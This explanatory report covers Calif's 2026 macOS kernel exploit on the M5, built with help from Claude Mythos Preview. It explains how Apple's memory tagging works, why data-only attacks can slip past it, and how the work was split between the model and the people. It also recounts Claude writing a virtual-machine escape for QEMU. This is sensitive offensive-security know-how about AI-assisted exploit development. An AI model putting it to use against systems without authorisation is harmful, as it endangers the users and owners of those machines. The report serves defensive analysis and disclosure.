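# The macOS exploit that Calif built with Claude Mythos Preview

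## The exploit, the company and the AI model

On 14 May 2026 the security firm Calif announced a program that gives an ordinary user account full control of a Mac. The Mac had the M5, the chip in Apple's latest MacBooks, which includes a hardware defence that Apple had spent five years building against this type of attack. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model developed by Anthropic and released only to selected organisations, helped Calif find the two software flaws that the program uses and write the program. Apple fixed both flaws in July 2026.

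Robert McMillan reported the attack in the Wall Street Journal on the same day that Calif described it on its own blog. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026), a post on a weblog about Apple, called the newspaper's story "heavy on hyperbole" and thin on technical detail, and preferred Calif's version. In a passage quoted in Christoffel's *New macOS vulnerabilities were exposed by Anthropic's Mythos*, McMillan wrote that if the exploit were chained together with other attacks, a hacker could use it to seize control of a computer. Some retellings, including Engadget's *Security researchers, aided by Anthropic's Mythos, claim to have breached macOS*, left out this important condition.

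### From an ordinary account to the whole machine

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and every other program. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or send something over the network, and the kernel checks whether the account running the program has the right to do so. Most people use a Mac from an account with limited rights. Root, the account with the highest ordinary privileges, can read or change almost anything.

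Calif's exploit is a local privilege escalation, which means that it gains higher privileges on a machine where the attacker can already run programs. For example, a pupil logged in to a student account on a shared school Mac can write and save an essay, but the kernel prevents the pupil from opening other users' files or switching off the school's supervision software. If the pupil ran a program like Calif's, a command window would open moments later in which every instruction runs as root, without anyone typing an administrator's password. The kernel would then no longer block those actions.

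It is possible because the kernel is a program, written by people who make mistakes. A mistake that an attacker could use is called a vulnerability, or flaw. An exploit is a working program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to do something forbidden. Many flaws do nothing worse than crash the machine, and exploiting a flaw can take far more skill than noticing it. Some attacks need several flaws used together, which is called an exploit chain. Calif's chain combines two flaws with several other techniques.

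Both flaws allow memory corruption, which means making a program read or write memory in a way its developers did not intend. If a program writes past the end of its own memory, or keeps using memory it has already released, it can overwrite data that belongs to something else. Inside the kernel, that may be data the whole system's security depends on. Calif describes memory corruption as the most common class of vulnerability on all platforms, including Apple's. On the M5, Apple counters it with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which has the processor check labels on memory before a program can access it.

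Calif's exploit starts from an unprivileged local user, so an attacker must first get a program running on the Mac, perhaps by tricking the owner into opening a malicious download or by exploiting a separate flaw in the web browser. These are the "other attacks" in McMillan's condition. Privilege escalation usually comes in the middle of a larger break-in. The intruder starts with only the rights of the compromised account or application, uses the escalation to gain more, and then steals data or works to stay hidden.

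A remote attack does not need that first step, and in August Calif (2026) published two exploits that gave root on a Mac remotely, before any login. The May exploit was therefore probably not the most dangerous thing Calif disclosed that year for ordinary Mac owners. It is notable for the defence it got past, a judgement Daring Fireball also made on the day. To the best of Calif's knowledge, it was the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on hardware with MIE. Earlier private ones may have existed, since intelligence services and the companies that sell exploits to them do not announce what they have.

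### Calif and its stake in the result

McMillan placed Calif in Palo Alto. Calif's own page, *$ cat mission.txt*, says only that the company comes from California and has some 60 people across five continents. Its chief, Thai Duong, spent twelve years at Google and co-discovered BEAST, CRIME and POODLE, three well-known attacks on the encryption of web traffic. Bruce Dang, who found the two macOS flaws, had worked at Apple for years. Dion Blazakis, who joined the firm during the work, co-wrote a standard handbook on hacking the iPhone and won the iPhone target at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2011. Very few companies of any size could have assigned people with this experience, although the team was small and Calif's announcement presents the exploit as a sign that AI lets small teams do what once took whole organisations.

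Customers pay Calif to break into their systems and then help fix them. About half of its work concerns AI. On its services page, Calif offers to attack AI models for their developers and to measure what a model can do against real targets. It also sells what it calls AI-driven vulnerability research, in which it sets up automated systems that find, exploit and patch bugs, then hands those systems over to the customer. The page displays the names of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and Calif says on its blog that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "call us first".

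Public vulnerability records also link Calif to Anthropic. *Vulnerability Credits*, a database kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), attributes twelve security advisories to Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Two more credit the firm alongside Milad Nasr, an Anthropic researcher. Only four are credited to Calif.io alone, although others credit individual members of staff.

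Calif therefore had a commercial interest in crediting both the model and the people. It sells the work of expert hackers working with AI models, and its announcement concluded that the exploit "says something strong about this pairing". It would have been awkward for that business if the model had done everything alone or contributed nothing. This interest matters when judging how much the model and the people each contributed, because Calif is the main source on that question. It doesn't cast doubt on the exploit itself, since Apple went on to fix the flaws.

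The early coverage included one outside opinion, from Michał Zalewski, but he may already have been connected to Calif. iClarified's *Researchers Bypass Advanced macOS Security Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), which relayed the Journal's reporting, described him as a former Google security researcher who had reviewed Calif's work. He thought the work was significant because macOS is among the hardest targets, and added that some of the excitement about Mythos might be overblown. Calif now lists Zalewski among its leadership but does not say when he joined, so his remarks cannot count as an independent check until that date is known.

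The Mac exploit grew out of a project that was as much about publicity as research. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) announced a "Month of AI-Discovered Bugs", to run until the end of April, in which the firm would publish the most interesting flaws it could find by pairing leading models with human experts. The first two entries, dated 30 March, described flaws in the text editors Vim and GNU Emacs that let an attacker run code on a user's machine just by getting the user to open a file. In mid-April Calif described how Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had helped it take apart an iPhone exploit and adapt it to a Mac. A week later it published what it called an autonomous analysis of a flaw in Apple's kernel.

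Dang found the two new flaws three days after that. Calif calls the Mac attack an accidental discovery. That may well be true of the particular flaws, but the firm had by then spent weeks using Claude on Apple's software. Tom's Hardware counted the exploit as part of the series, although the announcement came two weeks after the series was due to end. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, posted in July, puts the firm's total since March at 38 vulnerabilities reported to Apple.

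### Claude Mythos Preview and who could use it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described it as a general-purpose model whose skill in computer security followed from its skill in programming and reasoning. Anthropic judged that it could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

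One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the later Mac case. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the kernel of Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, and chained them together to go from ordinary user access to complete control. Anthropic stated that the model did this autonomously, but Duong told the Journal that Mythos alone could not have pulled off the Mac exploit. Both statements can be true, because the targets differed and Calif's had a new defence. The main question about the Mac exploit is how much of it was the model's work.

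Anthropic restricted access because attackers as well as defenders can use a model that finds flaws, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to build equally capable models before long. Project Glasswing was meant to give the people who maintain important software a head start. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Apple. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Apple therefore had access to the same model during the weeks in which Calif found the flaws.

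Calif was not one of the launch partners, and Anthropic's announcement did not name the 40-odd other organisations. TechRadar's *'This work is a glimpse of what is coming'* reported that Anthropic let Calif and a handful of other technology companies use the model in April, and McMillan wrote that the researchers had been testing an early version that month. Calif's announcement does not give the terms of access, including whether the firm paid or whether Anthropic had any say in the choice of target. The jointly credited advisories suggest a closer relationship than that of an ordinary customer, but they do not establish one for this exploit. Access was clearly valuable, since Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent the two months after the April announcement lobbying Anthropic for it.

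By December 2026 Anthropic had put models of this class on general sale but blocked most security work in them, beginning with Fable 5, whose release Nolan (2026) reported in June. Verified security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through a scheme that Anthropic extended to the newer Mythos models in October (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The scheme admits individuals for defensive work but reserves exploit development for approved organisations (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

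### Dates, April to August 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **25 April:** Bruce Dang of Calif found the two macOS flaws.
- **1 May:** Calif had a working exploit.
- **Week of 11 May:** Calif handed Apple a 55-page report in person at Apple's headquarters in Cupertino.
- **Same week:** Apple released macOS 26.5 and credited Calif and Anthropic with a kernel flaw; MacRumors' *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* could not tell whether it belonged to this exploit.
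- **14 May:** Calif and the Wall Street Journal made the exploit public.
- **2 June:** Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.
- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to vetted partners.
- **Later in June:** the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both new models.
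- **27 June:** Selected organisations were getting Mythos back with the government's permission, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.
- **27 July:** with Apple's fixes available in macOS 26.6, Calif described the two flaws and challenged others to build an exploit from them.
- **5 August:** Calif presented the exploit at Black Hat USA, a security conference, as noted that day by Twinkle, in *Calif MIE, Part I*, a post by an AI agent that had tried to rebuild it.
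- **21 August:** Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offered business customers scans of their own code by Mythos 5, without direct use of the model.

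## How Apple's memory protection works and what it leaves open

Apple designed Memory Integrity Enforcement on the assumption that its kernel will always contain flaws. The protection is meant to stop attackers from using the memory corruption those flaws cause, rather than to remove the flaws, so its strength determines how hard the exploit was for Calif and Mythos Preview to build. Apple and Arm have published enough about the design to explain, independently of Calif's account, what should happen when it works.

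Many of the flaws arise because engineers write system software in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory themselves, and programmers make mistakes. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses that attribute more than 70% of the serious flaws in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and more than 70% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products to memory errors. Newer languages such as Apple's Swift prevent most of these errors, but a kernel contains an enormous amount of older code. Apple's *Towards the next generation of XNU memory safety*, a post about the kernel that iPhones and Macs share, called it infeasible to rewrite large amounts of such code overnight. Engineers therefore look for ways to catch the errors while the old code runs.

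### Labels on memory

When a program needs memory, a part of the system called the allocator reserves a block of the requested size and returns a pointer, a number that gives the block's address. A program causes a buffer overflow when it writes past the end of a block into the next one, and a use-after-free error when it uses a pointer to a block it has already released.

With memory tagging, the processor can detect both. Arm, whose instruction set Apple's chips use, introduced its version in 2018 under the name Memory Tagging Extension (MTE). In its white paper on the scheme, Arm compares it to a lock and key. It works like this:

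1. The processor treats memory as a series of 16-byte pieces and keeps a tag for each piece. A tag has four bits, so it is a number from 0 to 15.
2. When the allocator reserves a block, it chooses a tag and sets it on every piece of that block. It also writes the same tag into the pointer, in upper bits that the address does not use.
3. Each time the program reads or writes through the pointer, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the tag on the memory.
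4. If the tags match, the access goes ahead. If they differ, the processor raises a fault, and the operating system normally stops the program.

Kaushik and colleagues, engineers at the chip maker Ampere, give an example with two adjacent blocks of memory, P and Q. The allocator has given P the tag 4 and Q the tag 1. If P is 32 bytes long, a program can write to all 32 bytes, but a 33rd byte would fall in Q. The program's pointer still has tag 4, which doesn't match Q's tag, so the processor blocks the write.

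To catch use-after-free errors, the allocator changes the tag when it reuses memory. If it reuses P's memory with tag 9, an old pointer with tag 4 no longer matches. In Apple's developer video *Secure your app with Memory Integrity Enforcement*, an engineer opens a photo that exploits a use-after-free error in a demonstration app. Without tagging, the app sends the user's private messages to a server, but with tagging on, it quits instead.

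### The odds and the cost of a wrong guess

A running system has far more blocks than tags, so many blocks have the same tag. An attacker who uses a stale pointer, or makes a program write to a distant address, may hit memory that happens to have the right tag. If the allocator picks tags at random, this happens 1 time in 16, and the processor catches the other attempts.

If an attack needs two independent guesses to match, the chances multiply, so it succeeds 1 time in 256, or about 0.4% of the time. With three guesses, it succeeds 1 time in 4,096. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (Serebryany, Stepanov and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper that urged chip makers to adopt tagging, made the same point about chains of bugs. But if both steps of an attack touch the same block, the guesses aren't independent, and one lucky guess covers both. The odds also depend on how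 many tags the system uses. Brand (2023), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, expected systems to reserve one of the 16 values, which would make the odds of a single match 1 in 15.

A tag check that a random guess passes one time in 16 would give little protection if the attacker could keep trying. With a fresh random tag each time, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ. That chance passes 50% at 11 attempts and 95% at 47, which software can make almost instantly.

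The main obstacle to guessing is the crash that follows a wrong guess. If a mismatch occurs in an app, the system ends the app and logs the event. A mismatch in the kernel crashes the whole Mac and forces a restart. An attack that depended on one guess would crash the Mac 15 times on average before it succeeded, and one that depended on two independent guesses would crash it 255 times. Those crashes would draw attention to the pupil at the school Mac long before the pupil got root.

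Repeated crashes can also reveal the flaw that attackers are using. In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine Pegasus, spyware sold by NSO, repeatedly crashing the apps it attacks instead of compromising them unnoticed. The crashes would alert the victims, and the developer would learn from the crash reports that a bug existed. High-end flaws already cost millions of dollars, and spyware companies stay in business by using each one many times, which they can't do if a few failed attacks expose it.

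How much this matters depends on the attacker. Brand assumed that a highly capable attacker would want an exploit to work about 95% of the time, but noted that some attackers can use a very unreliable exploit without much added risk of detection. For example, someone with the target machine on their desk loses little more than time when it restarts.

Catching one common error doesn't depend on chance. An overflow that runs straight from one block into the next always meets a different tag if the allocator never gives neighbouring blocks the same one. Apple's allocators follow this rule, according to *Adopt Memory Integrity Enforcement and Pointer Authentication*, Apple's March 2026 talk for app developers. Freed memory can get a similar guarantee for a short time. Apple's example for developers who write their own allocators excludes a block's previous tag when choosing the next one, so a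 stale pointer is certain to fail at first. The old tag can come up again once the memory has been reallocated more than once.

Microsoft estimated how well tagging would have protected against its own past vulnerabilities. According to Kaushik and colleagues' summary, tagging would be certain to catch about 13% of the reported memory errors, those in which a program ran into adjacent memory. It would have a chance of catching about another 53%, roughly half of them use-after-free errors and half accesses to memory further away. About a third fall into neither group. The shares in Apple's kernel may well be different, but tagging alone clearly leaves errors that an attacker could exploit.

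### What Apple added to tagging

Apple regarded Arm's original scheme as a tool for finding bugs. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the September 2025 announcement of MIE, described the scheme's weaknesses as unacceptable in a defence against real attackers. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version, which came out in 2022. MIE combines this version with allocators that separate memory by type and with measures to keep the tags secret. It first appeared in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, where it protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes by default. Apple's *Operating system integrity*, in the company's security guide, also lists it for the M5 and later chips.

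Apple insisted on synchronous checking, which catches a mismatched memory access immediately. Arm's original scheme also allowed asynchronous checking, in which the processor lets the access through and sets a flag for the operating system to read later. Arm suggested synchronous checks for testing and for especially valuable processes, and asynchronous checks for most software after release, because they are faster. Apple refused to use asynchronous checks because they leave a short period after memory is corrupted in which nothing has stopped the attacker.

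Immediate checks can slow a processor down, because it has to fetch and compare a tag before it can complete an access. In independent tests by Noh and colleagues, immediate checking made one program take 6.64 times as long on the fastest cores of Google's Pixel 8 phone. On the M5, with a newer set of test programs, the average slowdown was 2%, although a compiler working on one input took 29% longer. The M5 figures are preliminary and cover only the chip's performance cores, but they support Apple's claim that the checks are fast enough to leave on all the time, which few manufacturers had attempted. Google's Pixel 8 had the hardware in 2023, but its standard software left tagging off by default.

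Arm's original scheme did not check access to memory that has no tag, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could bypass the tag checks by directing an overflow there. The enhanced version on Apple's chips requires code that reaches untagged memory from a tagged region to have that region's tag.

Separating memory by type predates MIE and needs no special hardware. Many attacks depend on making the system treat one piece of memory as two different things, such as a number that a user can set and an address that the kernel trusts. In iOS 15, Apple gave the kernel an allocator that keeps different kinds of data in different regions, so memory that once held an address can't easily be reused for a number that a user controls. There are too many types for each to have its own region, so the allocator groups several together. It chooses the groups and their positions at random each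 time the device starts, so an attack tuned to one machine may fail on another.

Within a group, the allocator cannot keep small blocks apart, because it can set protections only for whole pages of memory, which are 16 kilobytes on an iPhone. Apple uses tagging to separate these blocks. Dividing the work this way also reduces overhead, since the processor has to check tags only where software alone is not enough.

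None of the odds hold if the attacker can find out the tags. To save time, modern processors start work on instructions that may turn out to be unnecessary, and the discarded work can leave measurable traces. *TikTag* (2024) used this effect to reveal tags on Google's Pixel 8. Apple designed its chips so that tag values don't affect this early work, and its system frequently reseeds the random generator that picks the tags. A separate monitor with higher privileges than the kernel guards the memory that stores the tags. Apple also limited Spectre V1, an older technique for leaking data through the same kind of trace. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more separate leaks to reach a 95% success rate, unless one of them was related to the bug in use. These claims rest on Apple's own analysis. Noh and colleagues tested only speed on the M5 and did not study tag leaks.

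Calif's exploit is the kind of attack this design is meant to resist. Apple's engineers assume that an attacker can already observe the system, call the kernel and do anything else the attacker's permissions allow, any number of times. A hostile program running under an ordinary user account fits that description.

### Apple's test against earlier attacks

Apple's offensive research team, which looks for ways to break into the company's products, worked on MIE from the start. Between 2020 and 2025 it tried to defeat the protection, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype hardware.

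For the evaluation, the team tried to rebuild sophisticated exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple's platforms so that they would work on a system with MIE. The creators of those chains had not faced MIE, and Apple expected attackers to adapt. The team therefore also selected more recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to remain exploitable, and tried every way it could find to exploit each one. Apple's *What if we had SockPuppet in iOS16* had used a similar method to test the kernel allocator against a single flaw from 2019, which Apple chose because so much about it favoured the attacker.

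Attackers can normally replace one memory corruption bug with another, but MIE blocked so many steps that the team could not rebuild any of the chains, even with new bugs. A chart in Apple's announcement shows the steps at which the allocators, the tags or both stop each of six real chains. Some memory corruption was still possible, but Apple found it too unreliable for an attacker to build on.

This is a demanding test, and including newer bugs makes it more convincing, but Apple was judging its own product. It did not say how many chains the team tried, identify the newer vulnerabilities or publish the attempts in a way that others could repeat. Whether people can rebuild an attack also depends on their skill and time, so the team's failure is evidence that the attacks are hard but cannot prove that none exist. The same team had also spent years finding weaknesses for Apple to fix during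 the design, so the finished protection was bound to do well against the kinds of attack that the team could think of.

The evaluation also concentrated on iPhone spyware. Apple notes that macOS is designed to run any code, whereas the iPhone's system allows only signed and trusted code to run. Anyone with an account on a Mac can run their own program, but an attacker usually has to break into an iPhone to do so. Success against iPhone spyware is therefore weaker evidence of how MIE would perform against a local attack on a Mac.

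Calif credited Apple's research with showing that MIE disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including the recently leaked kits Coruna and Darksword. This is broader than Apple's announcement, which mentions neither kit and covers only the chains its team tried. Apple also acknowledged that perfect security does not exist and that a few kinds of error survive MIE, in particular overflows that stay inside a single block. It called these errors extremely rare. A working exploit eight months later is consistent with all of this, but it proves that at least one way to gain root remained on the Mac.

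### Matching tags and wrong values

A tag check compares two four-bit numbers. It doesn't take into account what the program is about to write or why. The processor will therefore allow any write through a pointer with the right tag, even if the program should never have written that value.

For example, the processor cannot detect an overflow from one part of a block into another, because every piece of the block has the same tag. If a program stores a user's name directly before that user's permissions in the same block, a name that is too long can overwrite the permissions, and the tags will still match. Serebryany and colleagues listed this weakness in 2018, along with a harmless version. A 10-byte block occupies a full 16-byte piece, so a write to the 13th byte passes the check but lands in unused space.

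Most research on memory corruption distinguishes attacks by what they change. A control-flow attack changes an address that determines which instructions the processor runs next. A data-only attack leaves those addresses alone and changes other data that affects what the program does. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a study of a different hardware protection, gives the example of a variable that records whether a user has logged in. If an attacker's input overflows a nearby buffer and changes the variable to "true", the program treats the attacker as logged in, even though it has run only its own code, in an order that its developers allowed.

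Apple has a separate defence against control-flow attacks called pointer authentication, which adds a cryptographic signature to code addresses. The processor verifies the signature before it uses the address. Apple's engineers present this as a further barrier for attackers who have got past MIE and can already corrupt memory. A data-only attack largely avoids that barrier because it doesn't change code addresses.

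It does not automatically avoid the tags. In the login example, the attacker overflows a buffer to change the variable. If the buffer and the variable have different tags, the processor blocks the write. Now suppose the login code mistakenly sets the variable to "true" when someone enters an empty password. This code is supposed to change the variable, and it uses the correct pointer. The same write would be legitimate after a correct password, so memory tags could not distinguish the two cases. Arm excluded mistakes in a program's logic from the problems that MTE addresses. The same limit applies when an attack gets permitted code to write a wrong value through a valid pointer.

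Calif calls its exploit data-only, meaning that it did not take control of which code the kernel runs. The term does not indicate how the exploit got past the tag checks.

Researchers had studied such attacks for years before MIE appeared. Ispoglou, AlBassam and colleagues (2018) worked on automating them in *Block Oriented Programming*. *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (2019) noted that changing a single bit of a variable can be enough for an attack, and predicted that attackers would turn to data as defences made control-flow attacks harder. The survey also covered data-oriented programming, which can in principle perform any computation by manipulating data alone. Chong (2025), in the review *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, concluded that data-only attacks can do as much damage as control-flow attacks and that defenders had still not dealt with them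 adequately. Chong counts memory safety among the main defences, along with keeping data secret and protecting it from changes, so memory tagging is part of the response to data-only attacks, even though it cannot stop all of them.

"Data" has a narrower meaning in Apple's usage than in the term "data-only attack". Apple divides memory into "control", which includes pointers, lengths and counts of how many users an object has, and "data", which is nearly everything else. It considers pure data uninteresting to attackers and stores it separately. Much of what Apple calls control would be non-control data in the academic sense, because it does not determine which instructions run next. A data-only attack can therefore target the structures that Apple tries hardest to protect, so the term alone doesn't imply that Apple overlooked this type of attack.

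### Raising the price of an attack

Apple's stated goal was to make spyware attacks based on memory corruption "immensely more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". Its engineers tried to stop attacks early, while the attacker has little control over memory and few ways around an obstacle. Blocking one step can then make a whole exploit chain useless, forcing its builders to start again with new bugs. Calif judged MIE by the same standard, writing that it "was never meant to be hacker-proof" and that an attacker with the right vulnerabilities can evade it. After reviewing early hardware, Brand (2023) had concluded that memory tagging in general would not end the exploitation of memory corruption, but was by far the most promising way to make existing C and C++ software safer.

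By that standard, one successful exploit does not make MIE a failure. A more useful measure is how many flaws and how much skilled work and time the exploit took. Calif used two flaws and some of the most experienced people in the field, but it went from finding the flaws to a working exploit in six days. There is no published figure for how long the same team would have needed on a Mac without MIE, or on the M5 without Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from the six days how much harder Apple made the work or how much easier the model made it. Apple's evaluation can't fill this gap, because it ended in 2025, the year before Anthropic announced the model.

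## Calif's account of how the exploit was made

The main public record of those six days is the blog post in which Calif announced the exploit on 14 May. It describes a single case, which can prove that something is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens or what caused it. Calif's case shows that experts working with Mythos Preview could get past MIE on a Mac. It is much harder to work out how much the model contributed to their success.

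### Six days in April and May

According to Calif, Dang found the two flaws on Saturday 25 April. Blazakis joined the company on Monday 27 April. Josh Maine, a third researcher, built the tooling, and the team had a working exploit by Friday 1 May.

The outline leaves out most of what each person did. CyberInsider's *Researchers claim the first macOS kernel exploit on Apple M5 chips* reports that Blazakis joined the effort on 27 April, but Calif gives that date only as the day he joined the firm. Calif doesn't describe Maine's tooling. It may have been software for inspecting the kernel, or a system that let Mythos Preview run its own code on a Mac and see the result. The difference matters to anyone trying to repeat the work, because a model that can test its ideas usually gets much further than one that can only suggest them.

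According to most headlines, the exploit took five days. 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* used that figure and then quoted Calif's dates, which are six days apart. In May, Calif wrote "in a week". In July, it said that going from the discovery of the bugs to a polished exploit took about five days. In iClarified's summary of the Journal's interview with Duong, the five days cover only building the code that exploited the two bugs.

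The differences between these versions hardly matter, and all of them may describe the same week. Dang may have found the flaws at the weekend, and the team may have built the exploit over the five working days that followed. Calif has not explained how it counted the days, so this is only a plausible reading.

In every account Calif has given, the five days begin when Dang already had the flaws. The security site ironPeak wrote that the team went from "no bugs in hand" to a working exploit in five days, which would include the search, but Calif has not published how long the search took. The five days also exclude the team's earlier work. Calif says it had already been exploring how AI could help build exploits that still work under memory tagging, so on 25 April it may have had methods, test programs and useful prompts ready.

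9to5Mac also contrasted the five days with the five years that Apple spent on MIE, but the two jobs were very different. Apple had to obstruct a class of attacks on several kinds of device without slowing the devices down, while Calif needed one way to get root on one kind. MIE continued to protect M5 Macs against other attacks after May, whereas Calif's two flaws stopped being useful on any Mac that installed the July fixes.

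### The claim and the evidence for it

Calif said the exploit targeted macOS 26.4.1 running directly on an M5 machine, rather than in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), with MIE switched on in the kernel. The exploit gave an unprivileged local user root access using only normal system calls, the requests that any program can make to the kernel, so the attacker needed no special permission from Apple or the Mac's owner.

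This claim is narrower than "Calif broke MIE". Calif did not claim in May that the exploit worked on an iPhone, which was Apple's main concern when it tested MIE. Calif also gave no success rate, which matters on a system with memory tagging because an exploit that had to guess tags would usually crash the Mac. In July Calif described the exploit as "polished", which suggests it was much more reliable than that but doesn't tell us how often it worked.

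In May the public evidence was a 20-second video of the exploit running. A short clip can show an ordinary account gaining root access, but not who wrote the program or how many earlier attempts failed, so a very unreliable exploit could look the same as one that worked every time. Viewers also have to trust the people who filmed it that the protection was on.

The 55-page report would presumably have answered many of these questions, but Calif gave it only to Apple. The team printed it and took it to Cupertino so that it wouldn't get lost in a flood of submissions, which the team said had just happened to some Pwn2Own contestants. Withholding the details until Apple had a fix was responsible, since a public report would have helped attackers too, but it also meant that nobody outside the two companies could check Calif's account. Apple had not confirmed the account by 14 May. The company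 was still reviewing the report to validate its findings, according to the passages of the Journal's article in MacTech's *Security researchers say they have discovered a new way of circumventing Apple’s* (2026).

Some security professionals complained that Calif had made bold claims without enough evidence. One critique, jericho.blog's *Calif’s Bold Claims; Missing Receipts* (2026), appeared six days after the announcement. The objection was fair in May. Apple has since fixed the flaws and Calif has explained them publicly, so the objection to that part of Calif's account is now much weaker. It still applies to Calif's claims about the model, for which the firm has published almost no evidence beyond its own word.

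### What the model did and what people did

Calif's announcement divides the work as follows.

| Part of the work | The model's part | The people's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaws | "helped identify the bugs"; "discovered the bugs quickly" | Dang "found the bugs" |
| Building the tooling | Not stated | Maine built it |
| Developing the exploit | "assisted throughout" | The team, with no individual tasks given |
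| Getting past MIE | Not stated, except that doing so autonomously "can be tricky" | "human expertise" |

The announcement therefore credits both Dang and the model with finding the same two flaws. Most likely, Dang had Mythos Preview examine Apple's code, the model pointed out the flaws, and he recognised that they were real and useful. He would have done much more of the work himself if he had asked the model to look for one particular mistake in one suspicious file than if he had asked it to search a large body of code and then picked the best two results from a list. Calif doesn't say which is closer to what happened, or how many false alarms Dang had to discard.

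Calif attributes the speed to the fact that both flaws belong to known classes. In its view, once Mythos Preview has learned how to attack a class of problems, it can deal with nearly any problem in that class. The details published in July fit the claim that the classes are known. One flaw is a type confusion, in which code treats one kind of data as another. The other is an information leak, in which the kernel gives a program memory that still contains old data. Researchers have known about both kinds of flaw for many years. Apple also publishes the source code that contains the two flaws, so the model could read it.

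A model is well suited to reading large amounts of source code for familiar mistakes, because it doesn't get bored. The discovery still wasn't trivial, since Apple's engineers had the same code and access to the same model, and the flaws were still there. But two flaws are far too few to support the claim that the model can handle "nearly any problem" in a class it has learned, and in its announcement Calif doesn't report how many flaws in those classes the model missed.

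The announcement says that Mythos Preview "assisted throughout exploit development", which could mean that it wrote most of the program, or that it explained unfamiliar parts of the kernel and corrected small errors in code that people had written. News reports did not resolve the ambiguity. The Journal reported that the researchers wrote the software that links the two bugs, while MacRumors, summarising the same article, said they used the model to write it. Both could be accurate if the researchers gave the instructions and the model produced the code, in which case who decided what the code should do would matter more than who wrote it.

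Calif is clearest about the experts' role in getting past MIE. It says that the protection is new and among the best of its kind, so a model working alone may struggle to bypass it, and that the experts helped with this part. Duong was firmer, telling the Journal that Mythos could not have done it alone. Calif doesn't describe any attempt in which the model had the two flaws and worked without help, so we can't tell whether it tried and failed or whether the experts stepped in before it could try. Duong's judgement is worth taking seriously because he is an experienced hacker talking about his own team's work, but he could not observe what would have happened without the experts.

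Calif credits the model with finding bugs, but the Journal described the work differently. In the opening that Christoffel quotes, McMillan wrote that the team used "techniques they discovered while testing an early version of Anthropic's Mythos AI software", which leaves open whether the researchers or the model came up with the techniques. A model that can spot familiar mistakes in source code is useful for fast, thorough code review, but one that can suggest how to get past a defence eight months after its launch, with hardly any public examples to learn from, would threaten defences that nobody has broken yet.

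### Whether the model could invent

Duong's other remarks to the Journal suggest that the techniques came mostly from people. According to iClarified, he considered Mythos excellent at auditing code and reproducing already documented intrusion methods, but said it had not yet shown that it could invent entirely new ones. Zalewski's assessment was similar. He thought some of the excitement was overblown, but had no doubt that researchers could use the latest tools for meaningful vulnerability research and code auditing.

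The news site ForkLog overstated Duong's view by reporting that the model can replicate methods but not invent them. Calif had used Mythos Preview for a few weeks at most, and not seeing a model do something in that time is weak evidence that it can't. Duong was also describing one model in the spring of 2026, so his remark doesn't show what later models can do.

Two weeks earlier, Calif had described Claude doing something close to invention. On 28 April, midway through the week in which it built the Mac exploit, Calif published an attack on QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines. A program inside a virtual machine should not be able to affect the real computer underneath. By Calif's account, Claude needed only a handful of prompts to find a flaw that let one do so and to write about 1,500 lines of code to exploit it. The hardest part was getting QEMU to reveal the contents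 of its memory. Claude did this from a single prompt by combining three unrelated parts of QEMU in a way that nobody had published. Calif said that, as far as it knew, this was the first documented case of AI doing creative work of this kind.

This may be consistent with what Duong told the Journal. Claude combined existing features in a new way, whereas Duong may have meant a general technique that attackers could reuse against many targets. Calif also concluded in the QEMU post that the best human hackers still had some edge, "at least for now". But a new combination is hard to distinguish from a new method, and much of what human exploit developers do is also recombination. The two attacks also differed in difficulty, since QEMU is an ordinary program and Calif mentions no memory tagging among the obstacles Claude had to overcome there. I therefore read Duong's remark as a rough description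 of where the experts were still needed, rather than as a limit on what the model could contribute.

Calif provided better evidence in the QEMU case. It published the exploit, a write-up by the model and a full log of the prompts, which are about a dozen one-line instructions and show how little direction the researchers gave. But another researcher had already reported the flaw, and a fix was public. Calif wrote that it could not tell from the transcript whether Claude had worked backwards from the fix or found the flaw independently.

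Calif has not published a log of the Mac work. Such a log would probably have gaps too, but it would let readers see whether the experts or the model proposed the way to bypass MIE, how often the experts had to correct the model, and how much of the final program each wrote.

### How the press retold the story

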